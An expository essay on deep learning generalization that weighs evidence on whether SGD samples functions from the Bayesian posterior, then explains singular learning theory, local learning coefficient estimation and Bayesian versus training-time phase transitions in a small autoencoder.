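Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate $P_B$, because sampling random networks of this size until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible. As the layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance one can calculate from the architecture. With squared-error loss, conditioning this Gaussian on the training labels takes only linear algebra. They drew a million sets of test outputs from the conditioned Gaussian and labeled each output by its sign.

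The same few tens of functions account for 90 percent of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. The two probabilities for each function typically agree to within a factor of ten. Both methods found 913 functions, which hold 99.96 percent of the posterior's probability and 97.7 percent of SGD's. The average test error was 1.61 percent for the posterior and 1.88 percent for SGD.

The correlation also appeared for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere. It became much stronger as the digit training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It persisted when training continued for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data.

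The two distributions demonstrably agree over only part of the range of $P_B$. Estimates of $P_B$ vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, but a million runs are too few to measure a probability much below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior over the whole range.

The training settings produce smaller differences. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error on digits was 1.13 percent at a batch size of 32, 2.20 percent at 128 and 2.67 percent at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 percent, and the most frequent functions then appeared about as often as they did at 128. But with squared-error loss, larger batches gave lower error. Adam and Adagrad had nearly the same distribution over functions as each other, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two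 pairs differed noticeably.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalize at all. But the posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so when changing the batch size more than doubles the error rate, SGD is departing substantially from the posterior.

### Hard images and steep posteriors

The scatter plots are a weaker test than they appear to be. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of one factor per image. Two methods that agree on which few images are hard will therefore agree on the probabilities of thousands of functions.

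Suppose that ten of the 100 test images are hard and that the rest always get the correct label. One method mislabels each hard image with probability 0.10, and another does so with probability 0.15. The function with no errors has probability 0.35 under the first method and 0.20 under the second. A function with five particular errors has probability 0.0000059 under the first and 0.000034 under the second. The two methods agree to within a factor of six over nearly five orders of magnitude, although the second makes 50 percent more errors. So the experiment gives good evidence that SGD and the posterior tend to mislabel the same images, and weaker evidence that they sample functions from the same distribution.

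Two networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on many others. A larger test set would distinguish between more functions, but doubling its size would require roughly squaring the number of runs.

The Gaussian process approximation is another weak point. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay near that limit, and cite evidence that the approximation to the prior is accurate there. With cross-entropy loss they also had to approximate the posterior, and their estimates matched the SGD results less closely.

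I find the test with corrupted labels more telling than either objection.

When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the correlation became much weaker. The average error on 50 test images was 5.8 percent for the posterior and 13.4 percent for SGD. The functions that both methods found held 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 percent of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels making the posterior less steep, so that differences in volume no longer outweigh the other influences on where training ends. That is plausible, but an exact sampler would match the posterior however steep it was.

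### Networks drawn at random until they fit

With very small training sets, one can do without the Gaussian process and draw real networks at random, keeping those that happen to fit. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, called this procedure guess and check. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more space than those that don't. (The hypothesis concerns total volume, so any single minimum can be small if many others generalize equally well, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out.)

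Their networks had more than 10,000 weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and learned to separate two classes using 2 to 32 images. The comparison covered only networks with similar training loss after each layer's weights were rescaled to a standard size. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most random networks that fit have a higher loss. Matching may be reasonable for studying how loss relates to generalization, but it removes part of the difference that matters when testing whether SGD's end points resemble posterior draws.

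Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights also mattered. They obtained 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by random drawing, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and random drawing 82.8 percent. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Random drawing's accuracy stayed about the same, because shrinking a layer's weights in these networks shrinks the outputs without changing any label. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny soon after the network labels the last training image correctly, and SGD barely changes the weights after that.

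Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data. Training improved the networks' test accuracy in almost all cases. A process that sampled from $P_B$ would leave a collection of draws from $P_B$ statistically unchanged, so the improvement is direct evidence that SGD was not sampling from $P_B$. A posterior based on cross-entropy might match SGD better on this test, because it also gives more weight to networks that classify the training images by a wide margin.

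Increasing width improved networks trained with SGD but not networks drawn at random. Increasing depth made randomly drawn networks worse and never clearly improved those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture, at least with so few images.

### Volume and the amount of data

These experiments may disagree with those of Mingard and colleagues because the training sets differed in size. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets of intermediate size, using networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

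The algorithm takes a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and accepts a move to accuracies $(A',Q')$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

The method raises the current estimate of $g$ a little at every visit, which makes the walk less likely to return to the same accuracies. Once the walk visits all the accuracies about equally often, the estimate is close to the true count up to a constant. The estimates can be used to compare groups of networks far too rare to find by guessing. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

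The table below gives the test accuracies, in percent, for the smallest of the three architectures. The random column gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training data.

| Dataset, training images | Random | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
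| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Averaged over all architectures and both datasets, the advantage of full-batch training over random drawing fell from 27 percentage points at 30 images to 11 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate.

Some of this decline is inevitable as accuracies approach 100 percent. The ratio of error rates shows a mixed trend. On MNIST, random networks of the smallest architecture made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also cite work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on larger datasets, in which typical low-loss networks often generalized at least as well as those trained by SGD, though in one case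 the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Theory supports a role for data size. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ with weights drawn uniformly from those that fit $n$ examples. They assume that some smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, approximates the true function closely. One can place the small network inside the large one by restricting the weights that lead into its units, about $wWD$ of them, and leaving the rest free. If each restricted weight must fall within a fraction $1/q$ of its range, such networks fill a fraction $q^{-wWD}$ of the weight space. A network that errs on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\Delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\Delta n}$. Good networks therefore dominate once

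$$\Delta>\frac{wWD\log q}{n}.$$

Madhow and Wang show that $\log q$ grows at most in proportion to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $W=1000$, $D=10$, $w=10$ and $d=2$, the product $wdWD$ is 200,000, far smaller than the network's roughly 10 million weights, but the bound is still uninformative for training sets of 16 or 600 images. It also grows with $W$, so it doesn't explain why widening a network helps. They also show that if a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the error is at most about $W\epsilon$. For a wide network, this is useful only when very few labels are wrong.

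Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random drawing fails in a simpler model. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, written as a product of weight matrices, from a few linear measurements. As the inner dimension (the width) grows, randomly drawn networks that fit the measurements generalize no better than networks drawn without using the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights is known to do well on such problems.

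In the two-layer linear case, for example, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms. In the limit of infinite width, the entries therefore become independent Gaussians, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Mingard and colleagues use this same limit to approximate the posterior. However, Alexander and colleagues prove that random drawing improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A likely reason is that a product of many random matrices has one singular value much larger than the others, so the prior itself favours low rank.

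### Cold posteriors and long Monte Carlo runs

Outside these special cases, one can approximate the posterior of a finite network by Monte Carlo sampling. Wenzel and colleagues did this in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), with a sampler based on stochastic gradients. Predictions averaged over the posterior at temperature 1 were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Lowering the temperature well below 1 improved them, an improvement that became known as the cold-posterior effect. The result is in tension with Smith and Le's argument that a single posterior sample often has lower test error than the minimum of the cost function.

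Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). It treats the weights as the position of a frictionless particle rolling over the negative log-posterior, and accepts or rejects each new position to correct for numerical error. It requires full-batch gradients and an enormous amount of computation. At temperature 1, the averaged predictions were better than those of ordinary training and of ensembles of separately trained networks. The researchers attributed the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image), which has no straightforward Bayesian likelihood.

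Aitchison (2020) proposed a different explanation, that dataset curators tend to keep images with uncontroversial labels. If $k$ people must agree on a label that each would give with probability $p$, the likelihood of the agreed label is $p^k$. Its logarithm is $k \log p$, which is equivalent to using a likelihood temperature of $1/k$. Under either explanation, a better likelihood might remove the need for a low temperature.

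Izmailov and colleagues' ensembles provide the most direct evidence about independent runs. The ensembles' predictions were about as close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as SGLD's were, even though SGLD is designed to sample the posterior. The match was not exact, and on corrupted test images the posterior average did worse than ordinary training. In later work, Izmailov and colleagues traced this to directions in weight space that the training data leave unconstrained. Weight decay shrinks the trained weights in these directions, but the posterior stays wide, and corrupted images make those weights affect the predictions.

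### Agreement without gradient noise

Exact agreement with a posterior can arise with no gradient noise at all. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof of this for linear regression by Matthews and colleagues (2017). Let $X$ be a matrix with one row of features per training example, linearly independent rows, and more columns than rows, so that many weight vectors satisfy $X\theta=y$. Draw the starting weights $\theta_0$ from the prior, a standard Gaussian. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of $X$, so training changes $\theta$ only in those directions and converges to

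$$\theta_\infty=\theta_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(y-X\theta_0).$$

Training thus replaces the part of $\theta_0$ that affects the training outputs with the value that fits the labels, and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the two parts are independent under the prior, $\theta_\infty$ has exactly the distribution of the Gaussian prior conditioned on $X\theta=y$, so training from random starting points produces samples from the posterior.

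Minibatch gradients are combinations of the same rows, so SGD reaches the same end point from a given $\theta_0$, whatever the batch size. All the randomness in the learned function therefore comes from $\theta_0$. The result does not carry over exactly to deep networks in which every layer learns. When Mingard and colleagues tried a linearized model of gradient descent for a very wide network, the functions it found covered only 77.5 percent of the Gaussian process's probability and 65.8 percent of SGD's.

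Practical networks can also generalize well without minibatch noise. Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, matched the accuracy of a strong SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent. They needed explicit regularization, including a penalty on the size of the gradient that imitates an average effect of minibatches. This helps reconcile their result with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which plain gradient descent fell 14 points short of SGD. Small batches may help for some reason other than random exploration. In the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, full-batch training had higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons.

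Other optimizers also tend to find functions that generalize. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a standard image classifier trained with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods did far better than a linear model every time. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when a function fills a large volume of weight space, training also tends to reach it from a large share of starting points. They compare this to evolution, where a search often reaches common structures first because there are more ways to produce them. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, almost any search that stops at the first solution will favour the same functions as the posterior.

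Testing whether SGD itself samples from the posterior would require fixing the starting weights and varying only the order of the minibatches. A sampler's results eventually stop depending on its starting point, so runs from the same weights should reproduce the whole distribution over functions. If most of the variety in functions disappeared, the match between $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ and $P_B$ would come from the architecture and the initialization.

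## How does singular learning theory trade loss against complexity?

Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the posterior's balance between fit and volume shifts as the dataset grows. With $n$ training examples, the negative log posterior probability of a region of parameter space is, up to a constant shared by all regions, about $n$ times its loss per example plus $\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ measures the region's complexity. (In earlier formulas $\lambda$ was the weight-decay coefficient.) The first term grows faster than the second, so complexity can decide between two regions when data are scarce, but any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs it. The theory's theorems apply to Bayesian learners and do not cover SGD.

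### Why the usual theory fails for networks

Classical large-sample theory assumes that different parameters always give different distributions, and that the Hessian $H$ of the expected loss curves upward in every direction at the optimum $\theta^*$. With $d$ parameters, the Bayesian free energy is then

$$F_n=nL_n(\theta^*)+\frac d2\log n+\frac12\log\det H+O_p(1),$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The posterior shrinks to a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, which holds a fraction of the prior proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that fraction is $\frac d2\log n$. Every minimum of a given model incurs this same cost. Minima differ only in their loss and in the curvature term, which does not grow with $n$ and is the source of the Occam factor that Smith and Le used.

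Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, if all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. The loss is constant along such a set of parameters, so $H$ has a zero eigenvalue there and the logarithm of its determinant is minus infinity. Statisticians call such a model singular. The classical formula still works in the mildest cases, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, because a parameter that never has any effect can be left out of the count. But where flat directions cross, or where the loss rises as a fourth or higher power, no count of parameters gives the right answer.

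### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

Watanabe's replacement for $d/2$ comes from the volume of nearly optimal parameters. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the set whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, is a secondary correction.

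For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the set with loss below 0.0001 runs from −0.01 to 0.01 and has length 0.02. With loss $w^4$, it runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has length 0.2. The exponent $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for $w^2$ and $1/4$ for $w^4$. When $m=1$, halving the loss tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter to within half the tolerance.

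A quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$. With two parameters and loss $a^2+b^2$, the region with loss below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.0003. Levine compares this kind of bowl with the loss $a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes. On the square from −1 to 1, the region with loss below 0.0001 then has an area of 0.22, about 700 times larger. This loss has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, because the two lines of zero loss cross. The two-parameter model of Ziyin and colleagues, which multiplies the input by $u$ and $w$, has the same geometry if the correct product is zero. If the correct product is 1, the optimal set is a smooth curve, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. The data change only $m$ in this model, but Lau and colleagues note that $\lambda$ can also depend on the data in singular models.

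Smoothly stretching or bending the parameter space changes volumes by a bounded factor, which affects $c$ but not $\lambda$. Curvature is a less reliable measure of flatness because, as is well known, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes the curvature without changing the function. The invariance of $\lambda$ holds only in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, since the volume at any fixed tolerance does change.

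Exact values of $\lambda$ are hard to find because the general method requires resolving singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry. Formulas exist for some special cases, including deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and compares it to shopping on a budget. Suppose a network has one input, one output, 13 hidden units and the swish activation $x/(1+e^{-x})$, and the true output is zero apart from noise. The budget is 13, and each nonzero term in the activation's Taylor series is priced at its degree. Buying the cheapest terms first, the budget covers exactly four, since $1+2+4+6=13$. The bound is half the number of terms bought, so $\lambda$ is at most 2. A regular model with the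 same 26 weights would have $\lambda=13$.

### Watanabe's expansion

The volume law leads to the free energy by a short calculation. If one replaces the training loss by its expected value and measures it from its minimum, the posterior's normalizing constant is the integral of $e^{-n\epsilon}$ over parameters sorted by their excess loss $\epsilon$. With $V=c\epsilon^\lambda$ this is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\epsilon}\,c\lambda\epsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\epsilon=c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda},$$

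where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Minus its logarithm is $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant. Watanabe proved that the random difference between the training loss and the expected loss does not spoil this result:

$$F_n=nL_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The theorem requires a bounded parameter space, a prior that is positive at the optimum, and a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals its own Taylor series). ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner, though Lau and colleagues say most of the conditions can be relaxed case by case. The theorem also requires "relatively finite variance", which means that near the optimum, the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and any others is at most a constant times its mean. This holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly.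 Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

The expansion describes the same tradeoff as the free-energy functional at temperature 1. In the idealized calculation, the average total loss under the posterior is $\lambda$ nats above its minimum. The rest of the complexity term is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which grows as $\lambda\log n$. So nearly all of the complexity term comes from narrowing the prior down to a small set of good parameters.

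### Two competing regions

One can apply the expansion separately to a region around each local minimum. Let $F_n(A)$ be minus the log of the likelihood integrated over the part of the prior in region $A$. The posterior probability of $A$ is then proportional to $e^{-F_n(A)}$. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the resulting comparison as

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid D)}{p(B\mid D)}\approx n\,(L_B-L_A)+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n.$$

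Suppose region $A$ is simple, with loss 0.11 and $\lambda=10$, while region $B$ fits better but is more complex, with loss 0.10 and $\lambda=15$. Region $A$ then leads region $B$ by $5\log n-0.01n$ nats.

| Training examples | Complexity advantage of $A$ | Loss advantage of $B$ | Lead of $A$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
| 500 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
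| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 100.0 | −53.9 |

At 1,000 examples the posterior strongly favours the simple region, even though the other region fits better. By 10,000 examples it favours the better-fitting region. The change is abrupt, with the probability of the simple region falling from 95 to 5 percent over about 670 examples. Singular learning theorists call such a change a Bayesian phase transition.

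The crossing point is much less certain than it looks in the table. A difference of 10 nats in the terms the formula omits would move it to about 3,000 or 5,300 examples, depending on the sign of the difference. The losses in the formula are also training losses, which vary from one dataset to another. If the difference in loss between the two solutions has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across examples, the total difference at 4,170 examples has a standard deviation of about 6.5 nats, which is enough to move the crossing by about 700 examples.

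When two regions have exactly the same loss, the complexity term favours the simpler one. With the coefficients above, the odds in favour of the simple region would grow as $n^5$, so Bayesian learning prefers it however much data there is. If the simple region has even slightly higher loss, the preference lasts only until $n$ is large enough for the loss difference to outweigh the complexity term.

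The posterior does not always favour the region that predicts best. The marginal likelihood of $n+1$ examples is that of the first $n$ times the probability the model gives to the next one. So the average increase in free energy from one more example equals the expected loss on it, about $L+\lambda/n$. (Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is $\lambda/n$ has the same form.) In the example, the complex region predicts better once $5/n$ is less than 0.01, which happens after 500 examples. The posterior continues to favour the simple region for another 3,700 examples, because a region's posterior weight depends on its total loss over all the examples, including the early ones that the complex region predicted badly.

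### The local learning coefficient

The learning coefficient of a whole model depends on its most degenerate optimum, but training may end elsewhere. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient (LLC) for any local minimum $\theta^*$ of the expected loss. It is the exponent of $V(\epsilon)$ when $V(\epsilon)$ includes only parameters in a small ball around $\theta^*$ where none has lower loss than $\theta^*$. The LLC appears in the ball's free energy only if $\theta^*$ is also at least as degenerate as any nearby parameter with the same loss.

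*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reads a small LLC as low effective complexity. This is complexity relative to a particular parameterization, and it can disagree with any ordinary notion of simplicity. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 that outputs

$$w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the lookup table is correct, the squared error near $w=0$ grows as $w^{16}$, so its coefficient is $1/16$. The coefficient of the identity function is $1/2$. By this measure the random table is the simpler solution.

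They add that the example is contrived, since the weights of real networks behave more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions. To explain why networks learn simple functions, one would have to show not only that training prefers low LLCs but also that the architecture gives simple functions low LLCs. The function-counting experiments of Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence for the second claim, but they measure the prior probabilities of functions, not LLCs.

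### Estimating it from a trained network

The estimator relies on a fact about temperature. In the idealized calculation, if one samples at temperature $T$, the total loss exceeds its minimum by $\lambda T$ on average. Physicists know the quadratic case as equipartition, where each direction holds energy $T/2$. One can therefore raise the temperature, measure how much the loss increases, and divide:

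$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(\theta)\big]-L_n(\theta^*)\Big),\qquad T=\log n.$$

Lau and colleagues adapted this from Watanabe's earlier method for estimating the free energy. At $T=1$, random fluctuations in the training loss are as large as the quantity being measured. At $T=\log n$, the fluctuations add a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\log n}$, or 9 percent for $\lambda=10$ and $n=1{,}000$ examples.

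To sample near the trained solution, Lau and colleagues run SGLD from $\theta^*$ with gradients scaled for the higher temperature, and add a force $\gamma(\theta^*-\theta)$ that pulls the weights back. The sampler's target is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac nT L_n(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discard the first 90 percent of the steps and average the loss over the rest. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that $\gamma$, the strength of the localizing term, has to be low enough for the sampler to cover the basin but high enough to keep it out of neighbouring minima. If the sampler escapes to a lower loss, the estimate can be negative. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and objects that SGLD needs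 many epochs to settle. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient defined with this term equals the LLC.

The effect of the pull is easy to calculate for a direction with curvature $a$. It contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{na}{na+\gamma\log n}$$

to the estimate, instead of the $1/2$ it would contribute without the pull. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\gamma=1$, directions with curvature well above 0.0002 count almost fully, and those well below it hardly count at all. In a quadratic basin, then, the estimate is half the number of directions that are steep enough to notice.

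### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers can test LLC estimates on deep linear networks because the true learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues reported accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million parameters. But they compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient among all the optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the point they tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) address this problem in *From Global to Local* by constructing parameters whose LLC they can calculate exactly. Their benchmark includes highly degenerate parameters in networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights, and more typical optimal parameters in networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

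All five samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland tried were right on average at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the other runs were accurate. Two variants that adapt the step size in each direction, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are obvious, since it returns estimates far above $d/2$, the largest value possible in theory, when its step size is too large.

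We should expect the sampler to diverge in these landscapes. With loss $w^4$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ replaces $w$ by $w-4\eta w^3$, which is farther from zero than $w$ whenever $w^2$ is greater than $1/(2\eta)$. In a long enough run, the sampler's noise will carry $w$ that far. For this reason, the standard proofs that Langevin samplers converge assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so these proofs don't apply to networks with more than one layer. Hitchcock and Hoogland know of no theory that explains why local sampling works as well as it does.

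Researchers usually compare LLC estimates between networks or over training, so a constant bias would not matter. But in the benchmark, the bias depended on degeneracy. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate parameters and was accurate at typical ones, so it would exaggerate the difference between them. The adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC at typical parameters. On attention heads in a small language model, the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. Nobody knows the true values for these heads, so this is evidence that the RMSProp version is stable but not that it is accurate.

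### How much data is enough?

Even with a perfect sampler, Watanabe's theorem may not describe networks trained on realistic amounts of data. The theorem applies to a fixed model in the limit of infinite data, and it doesn't specify how much data is needed to approach that limit. Critics object that networks with millions of parameters may be nowhere near it, and that in the worst case the data required could grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

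A model with no singularities at all shows how large the error can be. Suppose that it has a million parameters, a standard Gaussian prior and a quadratic loss whose $k$-th direction has curvature $1/k^2$. The true learning coefficient is 500,000, so at 10,000 examples the term $\lambda\log n$ is 4.6 million nats. The actual complexity cost is

$$\frac12\sum_k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{n}{k^2}\Big),$$

which is about 154 nats. Most directions are so flat that the data have not yet constrained them. At a million examples the cost is about 1,570 nats, so it grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, not as $\log n$. With $\gamma=1$, the standard estimator would give $\hat\lambda\approx26$ at the smaller size and 211 at the larger. An estimate far below $d/2$ is therefore not evidence that a network is singular.

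A small change to the loss can also remove a singularity. Adding $0.0001w^2$ to the loss $w^4$ changes the learning coefficient from $1/4$ to $1/2$, because the quadratic term dominates once $w$ is small enough. But at a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume still shrinks with an exponent of about 0.25. The quadratic term dominates only when the tolerance is near $10^{-8}$, or with more than about 100 million examples. Real networks usually only approximate their targets, so such small terms should be common. Only exact symmetries, such as rescaling in ReLU networks, are sure to remain.

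The objection weakens the theorem's explanation more than it weakens the measurements. In the last example, the estimate would be about $1/4$ at ordinary data sizes, which describes the posterior at those sizes better than the true coefficient does. It makes sense to read $\hat\lambda$ as an effective complexity at a given amount of data, much as a physicist measures a heat capacity at a given temperature, and this reading does not require a singularity.

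The deep linear experiments partly answer the objection. The largest networks of Lau and colleagues had about a hundred parameters for every example, yet the estimates stayed close to the theoretical values. Having fewer examples than parameters therefore does not by itself make the estimates inaccurate. But these networks could represent the true function exactly, so their degeneracy was exact by construction, which would not be the case with real data. A more informative test would compute $\hat\lambda$ for an ordinary network at several dataset sizes. If the network is in the regime the theorem describes, the estimate should level off instead of growing as it does in the quadratic example.

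### Dataset size and training time

The $n$ in Watanabe's expansion is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. A phase transition in the posterior is a change in what a Bayesian learner would believe as the dataset grows, for example from 4,000 examples to 5,000. We cannot infer from it what happens between steps 4,000 and 5,000 of a single training run on a fixed dataset. The LLC estimate does not show this either, because SGLD only samples parameters near a solution that training has already found. A low estimate means that many good parameters lie nearby, but it does not explain how SGD reached that solution. Wang and Murfet, who use the expansion to choose training data, describe the step from the posterior to SGD as a hypothesis, not a theorem.

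## Does SGD prefer the solutions with a low learning coefficient?

During training, the local learning coefficient (LLC) usually rises as the loss falls. The LLC falls mainly after the training loss has levelled off, and only these falls look like a preference for low coefficients. Theory predicts such a preference when gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. With ordinary minibatch noise, SGD can slow down or stop at a degenerate solution before it reaches a more degenerate one.

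### Two kinds of transition in a small autoencoder

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the posterior's transitions, which occur as the number of examples $n$ grows, with SGD's, which occur over training steps $t$. The network, small enough to study both ways, is an autoencoder, meaning it is trained to reproduce its input. It has six inputs and two hidden units, and its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero.

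Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. The six arrows share two dimensions, so they spread out into regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network outputs zero for the sixth input. In a variant called 5+, the network always outputs the sixth input's average value, $1/12$, for that input. The 6-gon represents all six inputs. Chen and colleagues proved that these arrangements are critical points of the loss and calculated their learning coefficients.

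| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior by Monte Carlo, it moved between 600 and 700. This is one of the few direct confirmations of a Bayesian phase transition in a neural network, but the prediction needed more than the formula's two leading terms. With the losses in the table, those terms alone give a crossing at about 445 examples, or 1,010 with the factor of one-half in the paper's likelihood.

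For the SGD runs, the researchers fixed the dataset at 1,000 examples and started the network near a square arrangement of arrows. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus that matched the critical points. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, a pattern they call opposing staircases. One route led from a square through the 5-gon to 5+.

None of the transitions Chen and colleagues list reached the 6-gon, although at 1,000 examples the posterior already favours it over the 5-gon. The route ended at 5+ instead, which has the same coefficient as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so by the leading terms the posterior doesn't prefer it to the 6-gon at any $n$. They suggest that SGD may be able to move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon but is very unlikely to do so on any one step. They state that transitions in the posterior and transitions during SGD training have no necessary relation.

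They do propose a looser connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. When SGD moves from one solution to another, there should be some $n$ at which the posterior also switches from favoring the first to favoring the second. Their analysis supports this for all the transitions they saw except two, where it was inconclusive.

The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it seems, because a switch between two solutions counts even if a third holds most of the posterior at that $n$. For example, by the leading terms, 5+ overtakes the 5-gon in the posterior at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both. Ignoring constant terms, a switch exists whenever the second solution has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. SGD transitions lower the loss almost by definition, so the hypothesis mainly predicts that they also raise the coefficient.

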